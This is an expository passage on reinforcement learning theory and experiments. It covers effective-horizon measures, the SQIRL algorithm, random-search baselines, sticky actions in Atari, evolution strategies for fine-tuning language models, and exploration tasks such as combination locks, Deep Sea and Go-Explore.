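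Step 4, known as fitted Q-iteration, replaces GORP's exhaustive lookahead. In the earlier three-action example, the best first action is worth only 1/3 under random play. The first fit gives one of the follow-up actions a value of 1. The second fit takes the maximum over the follow-up actions, so it gives the best first action a value of 1.

The number of episodes still grows exponentially with k. GORP plays m episodes for each of the A^k sequences, whereas SQIRL plays m in total and relies on random play, which produces each sequence about once in A^k episodes.

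Settling the rules in order makes the method easier to analyse. Once the earlier rules are fixed, the states at step i always come from the same distribution, so each fit is ordinary supervised learning. In PPO and DQN, by contrast, the network determines the next policy, which determines the data the network trains on.

### The stochastic effective horizon

The definition of H relies on GORP, so tasks with random transitions need a different measure. Laidlaw and colleagues scale the rewards so that the total always lies between 0 and 1, and define the stochastic effective horizon at depth k as

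H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²).

Here Δ_k is the smallest of the gaps Δ_k(s) over all states and steps. If the task isn't k-QVI-solvable, H̄_k is infinite. The stochastic effective horizon H̄ is the smallest H̄_k over all depths. In a deterministic task, H is at most H̄ plus a small logarithmic term.

The two measures can still differ considerably. In the earlier ten-step tree, each right action earns one point until the first mistake. After scaling, each point is worth 0.1, and the smallest gap is 0.1, at the last step. This gives H̄ = 1 + log_2 100, or about 7.6, although H is 1. If the tree has a thousand steps, H̄ rises to about 21, because a mistake at the end loses only a thousandth of the total and is harder to detect. H̄ grows with the logarithm of the tree's length, so A^H̄ grows with the square of the length, not exponentially.

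### The sample-complexity theorem

The theorem assumes two things about the regression method. First, given m independent examples of random-policy returns, its mean squared error on new examples from the same source shrinks roughly as 1/m. Second, when step 4 fits the method to targets that contain errors from the previous fit, each new fit multiplies the typical error by at most a constant α, apart from sampling error that shrinks as more data comes in. The method doesn't have to be accurate in situations unlike those in its data.

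If the task is k-QVI-solvable and these assumptions hold, then with high probability SQIRL finds a policy within ε of the optimal return in about

k · T³ · α^(2(k−1)) · A^(H̄_k) · D/ε

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. D measures how much data the regression method needs. The proof starts from the fact that SQIRL can choose a wrong action only if some estimate is off by at least half the gap. The chance of this is at most proportional to the mean squared error divided by Δ_k², which explains the 1/Δ_k² in the definition of H̄. With enough episodes, the chance of a mistake at each step falls below ε/T, so the chance of any mistake in the whole episode is below ε. Since the total reward never exceeds 1, the expected loss is below ε too.

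The bound therefore grows only with the cube of the nominal horizon, but exponentially with H̄. For neural networks, though, it is far too loose to predict training times. Laidlaw and colleagues show that D grows with the product of the number of parameters, the number of layers and a logarithm. For a network with a million parameters and five layers, that product is about 70 million, before including the bound's other factors, while their experiments use only five million steps. Their proof also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

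Algorithms that seek out untried actions have better guarantees in tasks with few states, where their sample complexity has no exponential term. SQIRL's guarantee covers a much wider range of regression methods, including neural networks. That guarantee applies only to SQIRL, so the link to PPO and DQN again depends on experiments.

### Results with sticky actions

Laidlaw and colleagues first calculated how much lookahead the sticky versions of the 155 tasks require. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values earns at least 95 per cent of the optimal return, measured from the lowest possible return. Many of the others need a k between 2 and 5. The deterministic analysis required the full optimal return, so its figure of 104 tasks isn't comparable. The looser criterion is more informative about long games, but the theorem assumes exact solvability, so it doesn't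 cover tasks that meet only the 95 per cent criterion.

They then trained all four algorithms for five million steps per task. SQIRL used one neural network for all time steps, so unlike GORP, it could reuse a skill from one step to the next. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. On the deterministic versions, PPO had solved 95 and DQN 117. Because PPO solved about as many tasks in both cases, memorised sequences are unlikely to explain its success on the deterministic versions.

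| Deep algorithms that solve the task | Tasks | Solved by SQIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Both PPO and DQN | 67 | 57 |
| PPO only | 29 | 10 |
| DQN only | 9 | 2 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

SQIRL solves 85 per cent of the tasks that both deep algorithms solve and none of the tasks that neither solves. Some of this agreement must come from tasks too hard for any method that explores randomly for five million steps. Training times are more specific evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between SQIRL and PPO and 0.56 between SQIRL and DQN, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN, on tasks that both algorithms in a pair solve.

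These figures overstate SQIRL's performance relative to PPO and DQN. For each task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest m that solved it, but they tried only two values of one setting each for PPO and DQN. The training times also exclude the runs used for this search. They present SQIRL mainly as a tool for understanding PPO and DQN, and don't claim that it is as practical. They tuned GORP in the same way, so tuning can't explain why SQIRL solves so many more tasks than GORP.

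Whether an algorithm counts as successful also depends partly on chance. It is tested every 10,000 steps and solves a task if its average score over 100 test episodes ever reaches the exact optimum. A slightly imperfect policy can therefore pass by luck. In one level of the Procgen game CoinRun, PPO and SQIRL both count as failures because their best average is 8.8 and the optimum is 8.82.

### Longer games

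SQIRL solves none of the 18 Atari tasks that last 40 steps or more. PPO or DQN solves eight of them, including Breakout at every length up to 200 steps. The scores measure how far short SQIRL falls, which the required depths in the deterministic tasks could not do. Average scores can slightly exceed the optimum because they come from 100 test episodes.

| Task | Optimum | PPO | DQN | SQIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
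| Breakout, 30 steps | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.25 | 2.49 |
| Breakout, 100 steps | 3.08 | 3.12 | 0.81 | 2.44 |
| Breakout, 200 steps | 3.08 | 3.08 | 0.78 | 2.50 |
| Freeway, 50 steps | 5.75 | 5.78 | 5.76 | 5.67 |
| Freeway, 200 steps | 23.84 | 21.53 | 22.05 | 20.88 |
| Pong, 30 steps | −1.61 | −1.59 | −1.59 | −1.85 |
| Pong, 100 steps | −1.41 | −5.11 | −4.18 | −9.05 |

With at most five steps of lookahead, SQIRL earns about 80 per cent of the optimal score in the longer Breakout tasks and 88 per cent in the longest Freeway task. In Pong it loses nine points, while the best policy loses fewer than two. Possible causes include too little lookahead and too little data. SQIRL plays m episodes of T steps in each of T rounds, so five million steps allow 12,500 episodes per round in a 20-step task but only 125 in a 200-step task.

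Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the algorithms on six full-length Atari games with sticky actions, training each for ten million steps. SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three games and lower than both in two, while GORP did poorly. This answers the memorisation objection better than the earlier full-length comparison, which used deterministic games. It doesn't show that SQIRL plays these games well in absolute terms, since nobody knows their optimal scores. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a discount horizon of 100 steps, or about seven seconds of play, so none of the algorithms was learning to plan over a whole game.

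In *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, Chen and Paternain (2024) used random-policy values to train a transformer to choose actions in tasks it had not seen before. They labelled each training example with the action that earned the most reward when followed by a limited number of random steps. Their method beat the best competing one by a wide margin. But they restricted it to bandits, where no choice affects later ones, and to grid worlds with a single goal, because the actions in those tasks are ranked correctly by their values under random play. The result doesn't show how common such tasks are.

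### Continuous actions and partial observation

H and H̄ both depend on the number of actions, so neither applies directly to a robot whose joints can turn by any amount. Such a robot has infinitely many action sequences, and if values vary smoothly, some other action is always almost as good as the best one, so the gap is zero. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) identifies a substitute for the gap, the rate at which the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. As of October 2026, no one seems to have built a version of H̄ on this rate.

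The closest experimental evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the values of the policy that had produced the data, then improved that policy only once. On a large part of D4RL, a benchmark that includes simulated walking and hopping robots, this beat the published results of methods that improve the policy repeatedly. But the starting policy was often far from random. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) lists four datasets for each of three robots, and only one of the four comes from random play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that their method benefits from favourable structure in both the tasks and the recorded policies.

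Partial observation causes a different problem. If two situations look the same but call for different actions, SQIRL's regression averages their values. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) notes that the amount of exploration needed in such tasks can grow exponentially with the horizon. Most of the well-studied exceptions have a short window of L steps, and the amount needed is then A^L times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The formula resembles GORP's, but L is the number of steps the agent needs to tell hidden states apart, not how far ahead it must look.

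Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that planning over a shorter horizon may help when data are limited, especially if the agent can't observe the full state. They shorten the discount horizon, which reduces the weight of later rewards. SQIRL shortens only the lookahead and still counts rewards to the end of the episode, so Lefebvre and Durand's result doesn't test whether H̄ stays small when the agent observes only part of the state.

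## The view that the benchmarks are simple

If an agent can do well at a task by looking one step ahead and guessing what follows, the task may not require planning. On this view, shallow methods succeed because of the particular Atari games, grid puzzles and simulated robots they are tested on, and we can infer little from their success about long tasks in general. The evidence comes mainly from experiments between 2015 and 2023 in which researchers removed a learning agent's neural network, value estimates or observations, and sometimes the learning too, and found that it often still scored well.

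### Guessing the weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested five classic control tasks without any learning. For each of several network designs, they generated 10,000 small neural networks with random weights and recorded each network's average score over 20 episodes. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps, more than 3 per cent of the networks without a hidden layer solved the task, so finding a solution by guessing would take about 30 tries. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio had used the same method in 2001 to show that popular tests for recurrent networks were trivial, and Oller and colleagues draw the same conclusion about CartPole.

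If a share p of all policies succeeds, random guessing takes 1/p tries on average to find one. Each try is one episode of T steps, so the search takes T/p steps in total. As long as p stays the same, doubling the nominal horizon only doubles that total. CartPole has 2^200 possible action sequences, but a network with eight weights can produce only a few kinds of behaviour, and a fair share of them balance the pole.

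The benchmarks also differ in how easily guessing solves them. By the thresholds that Oller and colleagues list, guessing solved only one of the other four tasks, a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, and only when the network had two hidden layers. In Pendulum, the best guess scored −635, while solving the task requires about −140.

### Random search over linear policies

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) still used learning, but made it about as simple as possible. Its method, augmented random search, combines two ideas from 2017. Salimans and colleagues had trained neural networks with evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and move them towards the changes that score well. Rajeswaran and colleagues had shown that linear policies, which have no hidden layers, could compete with neural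 networks on simulated walking. Augmented random search trains a linear policy by making random changes to its weights.

In each test task, a jointed body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, must move forward for up to 1,000 time steps. The policy is a matrix M, which turns the observations x into motor commands Mx.

1. Set M to zero.
2. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
3. For each δ, play one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Record the total rewards r₊ and r₋.
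4. Keep the b matrices whose better episode scored highest.
5. Average (r₊ − r₋) · δ over those b matrices, divide by the standard deviation of their rewards, multiply by a step size and add the result to M.
6. Go back to step 2.

If M + νδ earns more reward than M − νδ, step 5 moves M in the direction of δ, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Without the selection in step 4, the average of many such moves points in the direction in which a slightly smoothed version of the expected reward rises fastest. The full method also rescales the observations so that each varies by about the same amount, and without this Mania and colleagues couldn't train the most complex body, Humanoid. The method learns only from the total reward of each episode, and never estimates the value of a situation or works out which step earned the reward.

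On Humanoid it found linear policies with average rewards above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time. It also took little compute. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 runs with different random seeds reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes. TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, took about a day, and evolution strategies took ten minutes but used 1,440 processors.

Random search was unreliable across the same 100 seeds. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the six bodies but only 20 per cent on the sixth, Walker2d. Some of the Humanoid policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards. On HalfCheetah, random search scored 5,024, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep algorithm for continuous actions, scored about 11,500 in ten million steps.

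The rewards were part of the problem with these benchmarks. Humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so a body that stands still for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000. Mania and colleagues note that earlier researchers had set the success threshold at 2,500 or 5,280, but reaching either score is little evidence of walking. Mania and colleagues' own method, random search, also learned to stand still because of the bonus. It succeeded after they removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores.

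### Walking without observations

A linear policy still reacts to what the agent observes. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, took the observations away as well. Their policy moves each joint i according to

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

Here q_i is the joint's target position at time t, a_i is the size of its swing, b_i is the swing's centre and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, and all joints share these two speeds. The formula uses no sensor readings, so a computer can calculate every target position before the episode begins. The policy has only about a dozen adjustable numbers, which an optimiser tunes using each episode's total reward, much as random search does.

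On five MuJoCo bodies, not including Humanoid, the oscillators scored about as well as PPO and better than augmented random search, but worse than SAC. On average, PPO had 800 times as many parameters as the oscillators, and SAC had 27,000 times as many.

Raffin and colleagues then trained both SAC and the oscillators in simulation to make a cat-sized, four-legged robot walk as fast as possible. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 metres per second, while the oscillators reached 0.36, the fastest walk on record for that machine. The real-robot result is weaker evidence for open-loop control than it looks. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in simulation but not on the real motors, whereas the oscillators produce smooth motion by design. Raffin and colleagues also deliberately left out the usual remedies,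 such as randomly varying the simulation during training.

Some feedback also remained, because the robot uses a standard controller that compares each joint's target position with its actual position and applies torque to correct the difference. But the policy doesn't respond to the state of the body as a whole, and its scores fell when the researchers gave the simulated bodies random pushes.

The small number of parameters does not reflect the designers' prior knowledge. They knew that walking is rhythmic, so they chose a formula that can produce only rhythmic motion. Each trial on the four-legged robot lasted five seconds at 60 commands per second, a nominal horizon of 300 steps, but the optimiser only had to find one good stride, which most of those steps repeat.

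### The Brute and the origin of sticky actions

Agents can take another shortcut in Atari games. The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent can succeed by memorising a good sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that does this. It stores every history it has tried in a tree, together with the rewards. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its rewards. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It never applies what it learned on one branch to a similar situation on another.

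In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute outscored the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues used a different protocol, under which the Brute beat DQN on two of five games. They then introduced sticky actions to distinguish memorised sequences from policies that react to the game, and repeated the comparison.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
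|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The disturbance is tiny. Here the 25 per cent chance of a repeat applies to each frame, so a new action starts a third of a frame late on average, or about six thousandths of a second at 60 frames per second. This lowered the Brute's score in Asterix by 96 per cent and DQN's by 11 per cent.

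Machado and colleagues rejected several alternatives to sticky actions. Starting each game after a random pause, or from a position in a human's game, leaves everything after the start deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can make a good policy fail in a game like Q*bert, where one wrong jump loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can still choose a different action on the next frame.

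A fixed list of actions can score well in a task and still be hard for a memorising program to find, as in Freeway. DQN scores about 32 in the deterministic game, and replaying its actions from one episode would give the same score, but the lists the Brute found scored about 1.

### Three separate findings

These experiments support three claims that are easy to confuse: a simple policy solves the task, the agent can do without feedback, and short lookahead finds the policy. Three toy tasks, each with two buttons and T steps, show that any two of these claims can hold without the third.

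| Task | A simple policy exists | Feedback is unnecessary | Short lookahead finds the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same button is right at every step, and only a perfect run pays | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right buttons follow an arbitrary code, and each right press pays until the first mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| A light shows which button pays at this step, and it changes at random | Yes | No | Yes |

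In the first task, a person who considers only the policies "always left" and "always right" needs at most two tries, but a random rollout earns a reward with probability 1/2^T, so the effective horizon H is about T. The second task is a longer version of the earlier ten-step tree, so H is 1. Its solution, however, is a list of T arbitrary entries that no short formula can replace. In the third task, the agent should press whichever button is lit. One step of lookahead is enough to find this rule, while a list fixed in advance is right only half the time.

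In real benchmarks too, whether a task has a simple policy is a separate question from whether short lookahead or a fixed list of actions can solve it. CartPole has a simple policy, but the pole starts at a random tilt, so the cart has to react. With sticky actions, SQIRL's shallow lookahead solved far more of Laidlaw and colleagues' benchmark tasks than GORP's fixed lists did. The linear policies for Humanoid are therefore not evidence that short lookahead would find them. The Brute's success doesn't show that Atari policies are simple either, since its action lists can be very long.

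Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measured how closely a task's ease of guessing is related to its ease of learning. Across 12 control tasks, they correlated a score based on how well random networks perform with the average performance of a range of learning algorithms. The correlation was only 0.139. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate it precisely, but the result gives no sign that tasks that are easier to guess are also easier to learn.

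The same random networks did contain information about how well learning algorithms perform. Furuta and colleagues calculated how much the choice of network reveals about whether an episode will come close to the best possible score. This quantity is high when some networks reliably do well and others reliably do badly, and it had a correlation of 0.807 with the learning algorithms' performance. Likewise, to be useful, random rollouts only need to score differently after a good action than after a bad one.

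The view that the benchmarks are simple is therefore right about a good deal. The 200 steps of CartPole and the 1,000 steps of a simulated walk don't measure how much planning those tasks need, and some of the thresholds for success were too low. But general simplicity can't explain why PPO failed on many of the 155 benchmark tasks, or why ranking the rest by the bound on H matched their ranking by training time so well. H measures one way in which a task can be simple, and some long tasks outside the benchmarks, such as those that defeat random exploration, are not simple in that way.

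### Random search on language models

Before 2025, researchers had mostly applied evolution strategies to networks with at most a few million weights, and many assumed that the method wouldn't be feasible for larger ones. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored higher. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, for instance 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

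On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10 to 60.5 per cent. PPO reached 20.1 per cent, and GRPO, a related method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, reached 32.5 per cent. Evolution strategies did best on all seven models tested. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for every model, but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each.

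The length of the answer may help explain this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in Countdown the only feedback, whether the answer was right, comes at the end. PPO and GRPO explore by sampling each token at random, so a longer answer adds more noise. Evolution strategies add noise once, to the weights, and the altered copy then answers deterministically. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019), in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon when exploring through actions. When exploring through weights, it doesn't depend on the horizon but grows with the square of the number of weights. By that analysis, evolution strategies should have been impractical for a model with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that they work because fine-tuning needs changes in only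 a few directions, but they haven't tested this.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, obtained less favourable results. With a similar computing budget, evolution strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but the models lost many of their earlier abilities. Evolution strategies also changed many more of the weights than GRPO did, and the changes were orders of magnitude larger.

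Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers. At similar rewards, its answers drifted less from the original model's with evolution strategies than with GRPO (0.27 against 1.59 on a standard measure of divergence). According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), model size may explain the disagreement, since Abdi and colleagues used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The two groups also measured different things, and a model can stay close to its old answers on one kind of prompt while losing abilities elsewhere. Others have used evolution strategies for goals that are awkward to train with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to reward agreement between a model's answer and a second answer about the first.

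Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, returned to pure guessing. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained language model, tested each on a small set of examples, and answered each new question by a vote among the best 50. They did not refine the copies further. On mathematics, programming, story-writing and chemistry tasks, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies using the same amount of training computation.

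Much of the gain came from voting. The single best copy did considerably worse than 50 copies voting together, and when Gan and Isola also used voting over 50 answers with the other three methods, all three reached about 79 per cent on Countdown. Some of the gain was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, guessing corrected the format of the answer in 19.0 per cent of cases and the answer itself in 12.3 per cent.

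Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded in 2001 that a benchmark was too easy if guessing could solve it. Gan and Isola instead argue that guessing works because earlier training has left many good solutions close to the model's weights. As evidence, they report that the share of random changes that improve a model rises steadily with its size, while guessing does not help a very small language model and scores near zero with an untrained one. Guessing can therefore fail on a task from scratch but solve it easily when it starts from a well-trained model. Similarly, H changed in the Atari and Procgen tasks when Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with a pretrained policy.

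## Combination locks and deceptive rewards

Random rollouts are informative only if a good action tends to score better than a bad one when the agent acts randomly afterwards. In a combination lock, where only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost always scores zero, whatever the first action was. With a deceptive reward, random play scores higher after the wrong action. If the long tasks that matter are like this, for instance because a project is useful only if every part works, then the success of short lookahead on many benchmarks gives little reason to expect it to work on those tasks.

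### A ten-step lock

In a variant of the earlier tree with ten steps and two actions, the only reward is 1 point for completing the full sequence of ten right actions. After the right first action, random play completes the sequence with probability 1/2^9, so that action's value under the random policy is 1/512, while the wrong action's value is 0. These values rank the actions correctly at this step and every later one, so k = 1 is enough in principle, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out.

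In practice the agent has to estimate these values. It needs about 355 rollouts that start with the right first action for a 50% chance of seeing a reward, and until it sees one, its estimates for both actions are zero. If a tie counts as a failure, the agent needs about 480 rollouts per action for a 50% chance of getting all ten steps right. That gives H_1 = 1 + log_2 480, or about 9.9. Deeper lookahead hardly lowers the total number of rollouts, because each extra step halves the rollouts needed per action sequence but doubles the number of sequences.

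H is therefore about T, even though k is 1. The lock is hard because it requires many rollouts, not deep lookahead. GORP would take about 96,000 steps, nearly twenty times as many as it takes to try half of all the sequences. In a fifty-step lock, choosing the first action alone would take about 4 × 10^14 rollouts, or twelve years at a million rollouts per second. Effective-horizon theory predicts this failure, so the lock is not a counterexample.

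Algorithms that adjust a policy gradually get stuck in the same way. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, considers a chain of states in which two actions lead back towards the start and one leads towards the goal. A random policy almost never reaches the goal in time, so a policy-gradient method estimates a gradient of zero. The true gradient is tiny, so the estimate is accurate in size, but it doesn't indicate which way to change the policy.

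### Locks with few states

A lock's difficulty also depends on what the agent can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose any wrong action in the ten-step lock drops the agent into a pit until the episode ends, and the agent can see which step it has reached and whether it is in the pit. The task then has about a dozen states. An agent that remembers what it has tried can follow the known path to its end, try a new action there, and switch to the other action in the next episode if it falls. It needs at most 11 episodes to open the lock. For a hundred-step lock it needs at most 101, while random play would need about 2^100.

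Suppose instead that every sequence of actions leads to a situation the agent has never seen. The agent then learns nothing about the other branches from a failure on one, and by Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case result, no learner can do much better than trying about half of all sequences. Yet H is the same as in the earlier version, which a methodical learner solves in 110 steps, because H depends only on the total reward of each action sequence and not on whether different sequences lead to the same situation.

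In the methodical approach, called strategic exploration, the agent deliberately seeks out actions it has not tried. Earlier work had concluded that learning from scratch often takes exponential time when the goal is far away, but Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change to the task's representation or the learner's initial estimates makes such problems tractable.

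Koenig and Simmons describe one such learner in *Exploration with and without a Map*. It loses 1 point for every action, and all its value estimates start at zero. Trying an action lowers that action's estimate below zero, so untried actions look better. As the learner moves, the low estimates spread through the explored region and push the learner towards unexplored areas.

If the task has n states and the agent can get from any state to any other, it reaches the goal in O(n³) steps. Koenig and Simmons also construct tasks in which any learner that starts without knowledge may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or about 21,000 for fifty states, so no method has a better worst-case order. In one family of examples, however, learning a map reduces the worst case from O(n³) to O(n²).

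R-MAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, extends the idea to tasks with random transitions. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and plans as if every unknown state gave the highest possible reward. If the agent follows this plan, it either receives close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of soon reaching an unknown state. It can reach unknown states only a limited number of times, because each visit brings the state closer to being known.

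Kakade proves that in a deterministic task with S states, a learner of this kind acts suboptimally on at most about S · A · T steps, and that no algorithm has a better worst case. With random transitions the bound is larger but still polynomial.

Collecting more data with a fixed policy doesn't have this effect. Lecture notes at RL Theory give a lower bound for that case of A raised to the smaller of the number of states and the planning horizon. PPO changes its policy as it learns, but it has nothing to learn from before the first reward, so in a lock it does hardly better than a fixed random policy.

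These guarantees are useful only when the number of states is manageable. In the branching version of the lock, S grows as 2^T, so S · A · T is no better than exhaustive search. Strategic exploration therefore solves locks in which the agent can recognise states it has already visited.

### Rewards that favour the wrong action

In the earlier three-action trap, a guaranteed reward of 0.4 looked better than a path to a prize of 1, because random play reached the prize only one time in three. Suppose the prize now requires d correct choices, each among three actions. The path to it is then worth 1/3^d under random play.

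An agent with lookahead k chooses the first k actions well and leaves the other d − k + 1 to chance, so it values the path at 1/3^(d − k + 1). Even with only one action left to chance, this value is 1/3, which is below 0.4. The agent therefore takes the wrong action until k reaches d + 1, the full length of the task.

Reducing the certain reward from 0.4 to 0.01 lowers the required depth only from d + 1 to d − 3, because the agent can now leave four choices to chance and still value the path at 0.012. To keep k at 2 as d grows, the certain reward would have to shrink by a factor of three for each added choice.

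More rollouts make the agent more likely to choose the right action in a lock, but the wrong one in the trap. GORP can still succeed through a lucky sample, as it did in the original trap, but only when k = d, one step short of the full depth.

A learner's own policy can mislead it, just as random play does. Kakade describes an example with two states. Staying in the first gives a small reward, staying in the second gives a larger one, and moving between them gives none. The agent starts with a policy that keeps it mostly in the first state. Staying there looks better than leaving, because the agent has not yet learned to stay in the second.

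The policy gradient gives more weight to states that the agent visits often, so it reinforces staying in the first state faster than it changes the policy in the second. The agent then visits the second state even less. In Kakade's calculation, the share of time it spends there falls by several orders of magnitude, and the average reward plateaus for a long time.

Adding rewards to make a combination lock easier to solve can also make the task deceptive. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only on arrival, it may never find the machine by chance. Rewarding it for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine provides frequent feedback but may lead it into a dead end.

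### Deep Sea

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of experiments from DeepMind that each test one ability of a learning agent. Its Deep Sea experiment is a small task that separates strategic from random exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move to the left gives 0. If the diver moves right at all N steps, it earns a reward of 1.

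The button that means "right" is chosen at random for each square and stays fixed throughout training. If it were the same in every square, an agent could earn the point within two episodes by pressing one button throughout the first and the other throughout the second.

Under random play, the right-hand move at the first step has two effects. It costs 0.01/N, and it keeps alive a chance of 1/2^(N − 1) of earning the point. The expected cost of the later moves is the same either way. The random-policy values therefore favour the correct move only if

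1/2^(N − 1) > 0.01/N.

At N = 11 the left side is 0.00098 and the right side is 0.00091, so the ranking is barely correct. At N = 12 they are 0.00049 and 0.00083, so the ranking is wrong. With lookahead k, the agent compares the total penalty for k moves to the right, k · 0.01/N, with a 1/2^(N − k) chance of earning the point. The last column of the table gives the smallest k at which that chance outweighs the penalty.

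| N | Random episodes that earn the point | Advantage of the correct first move under random play | Required k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | +0.00095 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | +0.00007 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | −0.00035 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | −0.00050 | 13 |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | −0.00033 | 23 |
| 50 | 1 in 10^15 | −0.00020 | 44 |

Osband and colleagues test the even sizes from 10 to 50, so random-policy values give the right ranking only at size 10. At the other 20 sizes, Deep Sea is both a combination lock and a deceptive task. The penalties for moving right total only 0.01 over the whole episode, one hundredth of the prize, but they raise the required depth from 1 to nearly N.

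GORP is unlikely to succeed through lucky sampling at N = 12 with k = 1. One successful rollout among m raises the average return by 1/m, which outweighs the penalty only if m is below 1,200. With so few rollouts, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than half. If m is larger, GORP needs more than one success, which is even less likely.

Deep Sea also has few states. The diver can reach only 1,275 squares when N is 50, so a methodical learner needs at most a few thousand episodes. Osband and colleagues gave each agent 10,000 episodes. DQN and A2C, a policy-gradient method related to PPO, failed as N grew. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew gradually with N, up to the largest size. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value estimates and follows one for a whole episode, so the agent can pursue an optimistic guess for many steps in a row instead of making isolated random moves.

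Later work suggests that the solution is less robust than this result implies. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) reports that Bootstrapped DQN does much worse in a version of Deep Sea with random transitions. Of the methods it compares, only its own performed almost optimally on both versions. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) reports another method that solves the 30 × 30 grid. A required depth of 23 means that values from random play are useless unless the agent searches 23 steps ahead. All of these agents avoid that search by learning better values and using them to choose one action at a time.

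### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

Deep Sea is artificial, but some commercial games pose similar difficulties. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long series of precise jumps and climbs to earn the first points. In Pitfall, the player looks for treasure and loses points in most accidents, so an agent that moves at random does worse than one that stands still. Under the standard test conditions with sticky actions, no algorithm before Go-Explore had scored any points in Pitfall.

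Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier exploration methods to two weaknesses. An agent may lose track of a promising place it reached, or fail to get back there because it keeps taking exploratory actions on the way. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, uses an archive to avoid both problems.

1. Shrink each game screen to a coarse image, and treat all screens with the same coarse image as one "cell".
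2. Keep an archive of every cell reached so far, with the best action sequence that led there.
3. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, and restore the simulator to that point.
4. Take random actions from there, and add any new cells to the archive.
5. After many repetitions, take the best sequences as demonstrations and train a neural network to match or beat their scores in a game with sticky actions.

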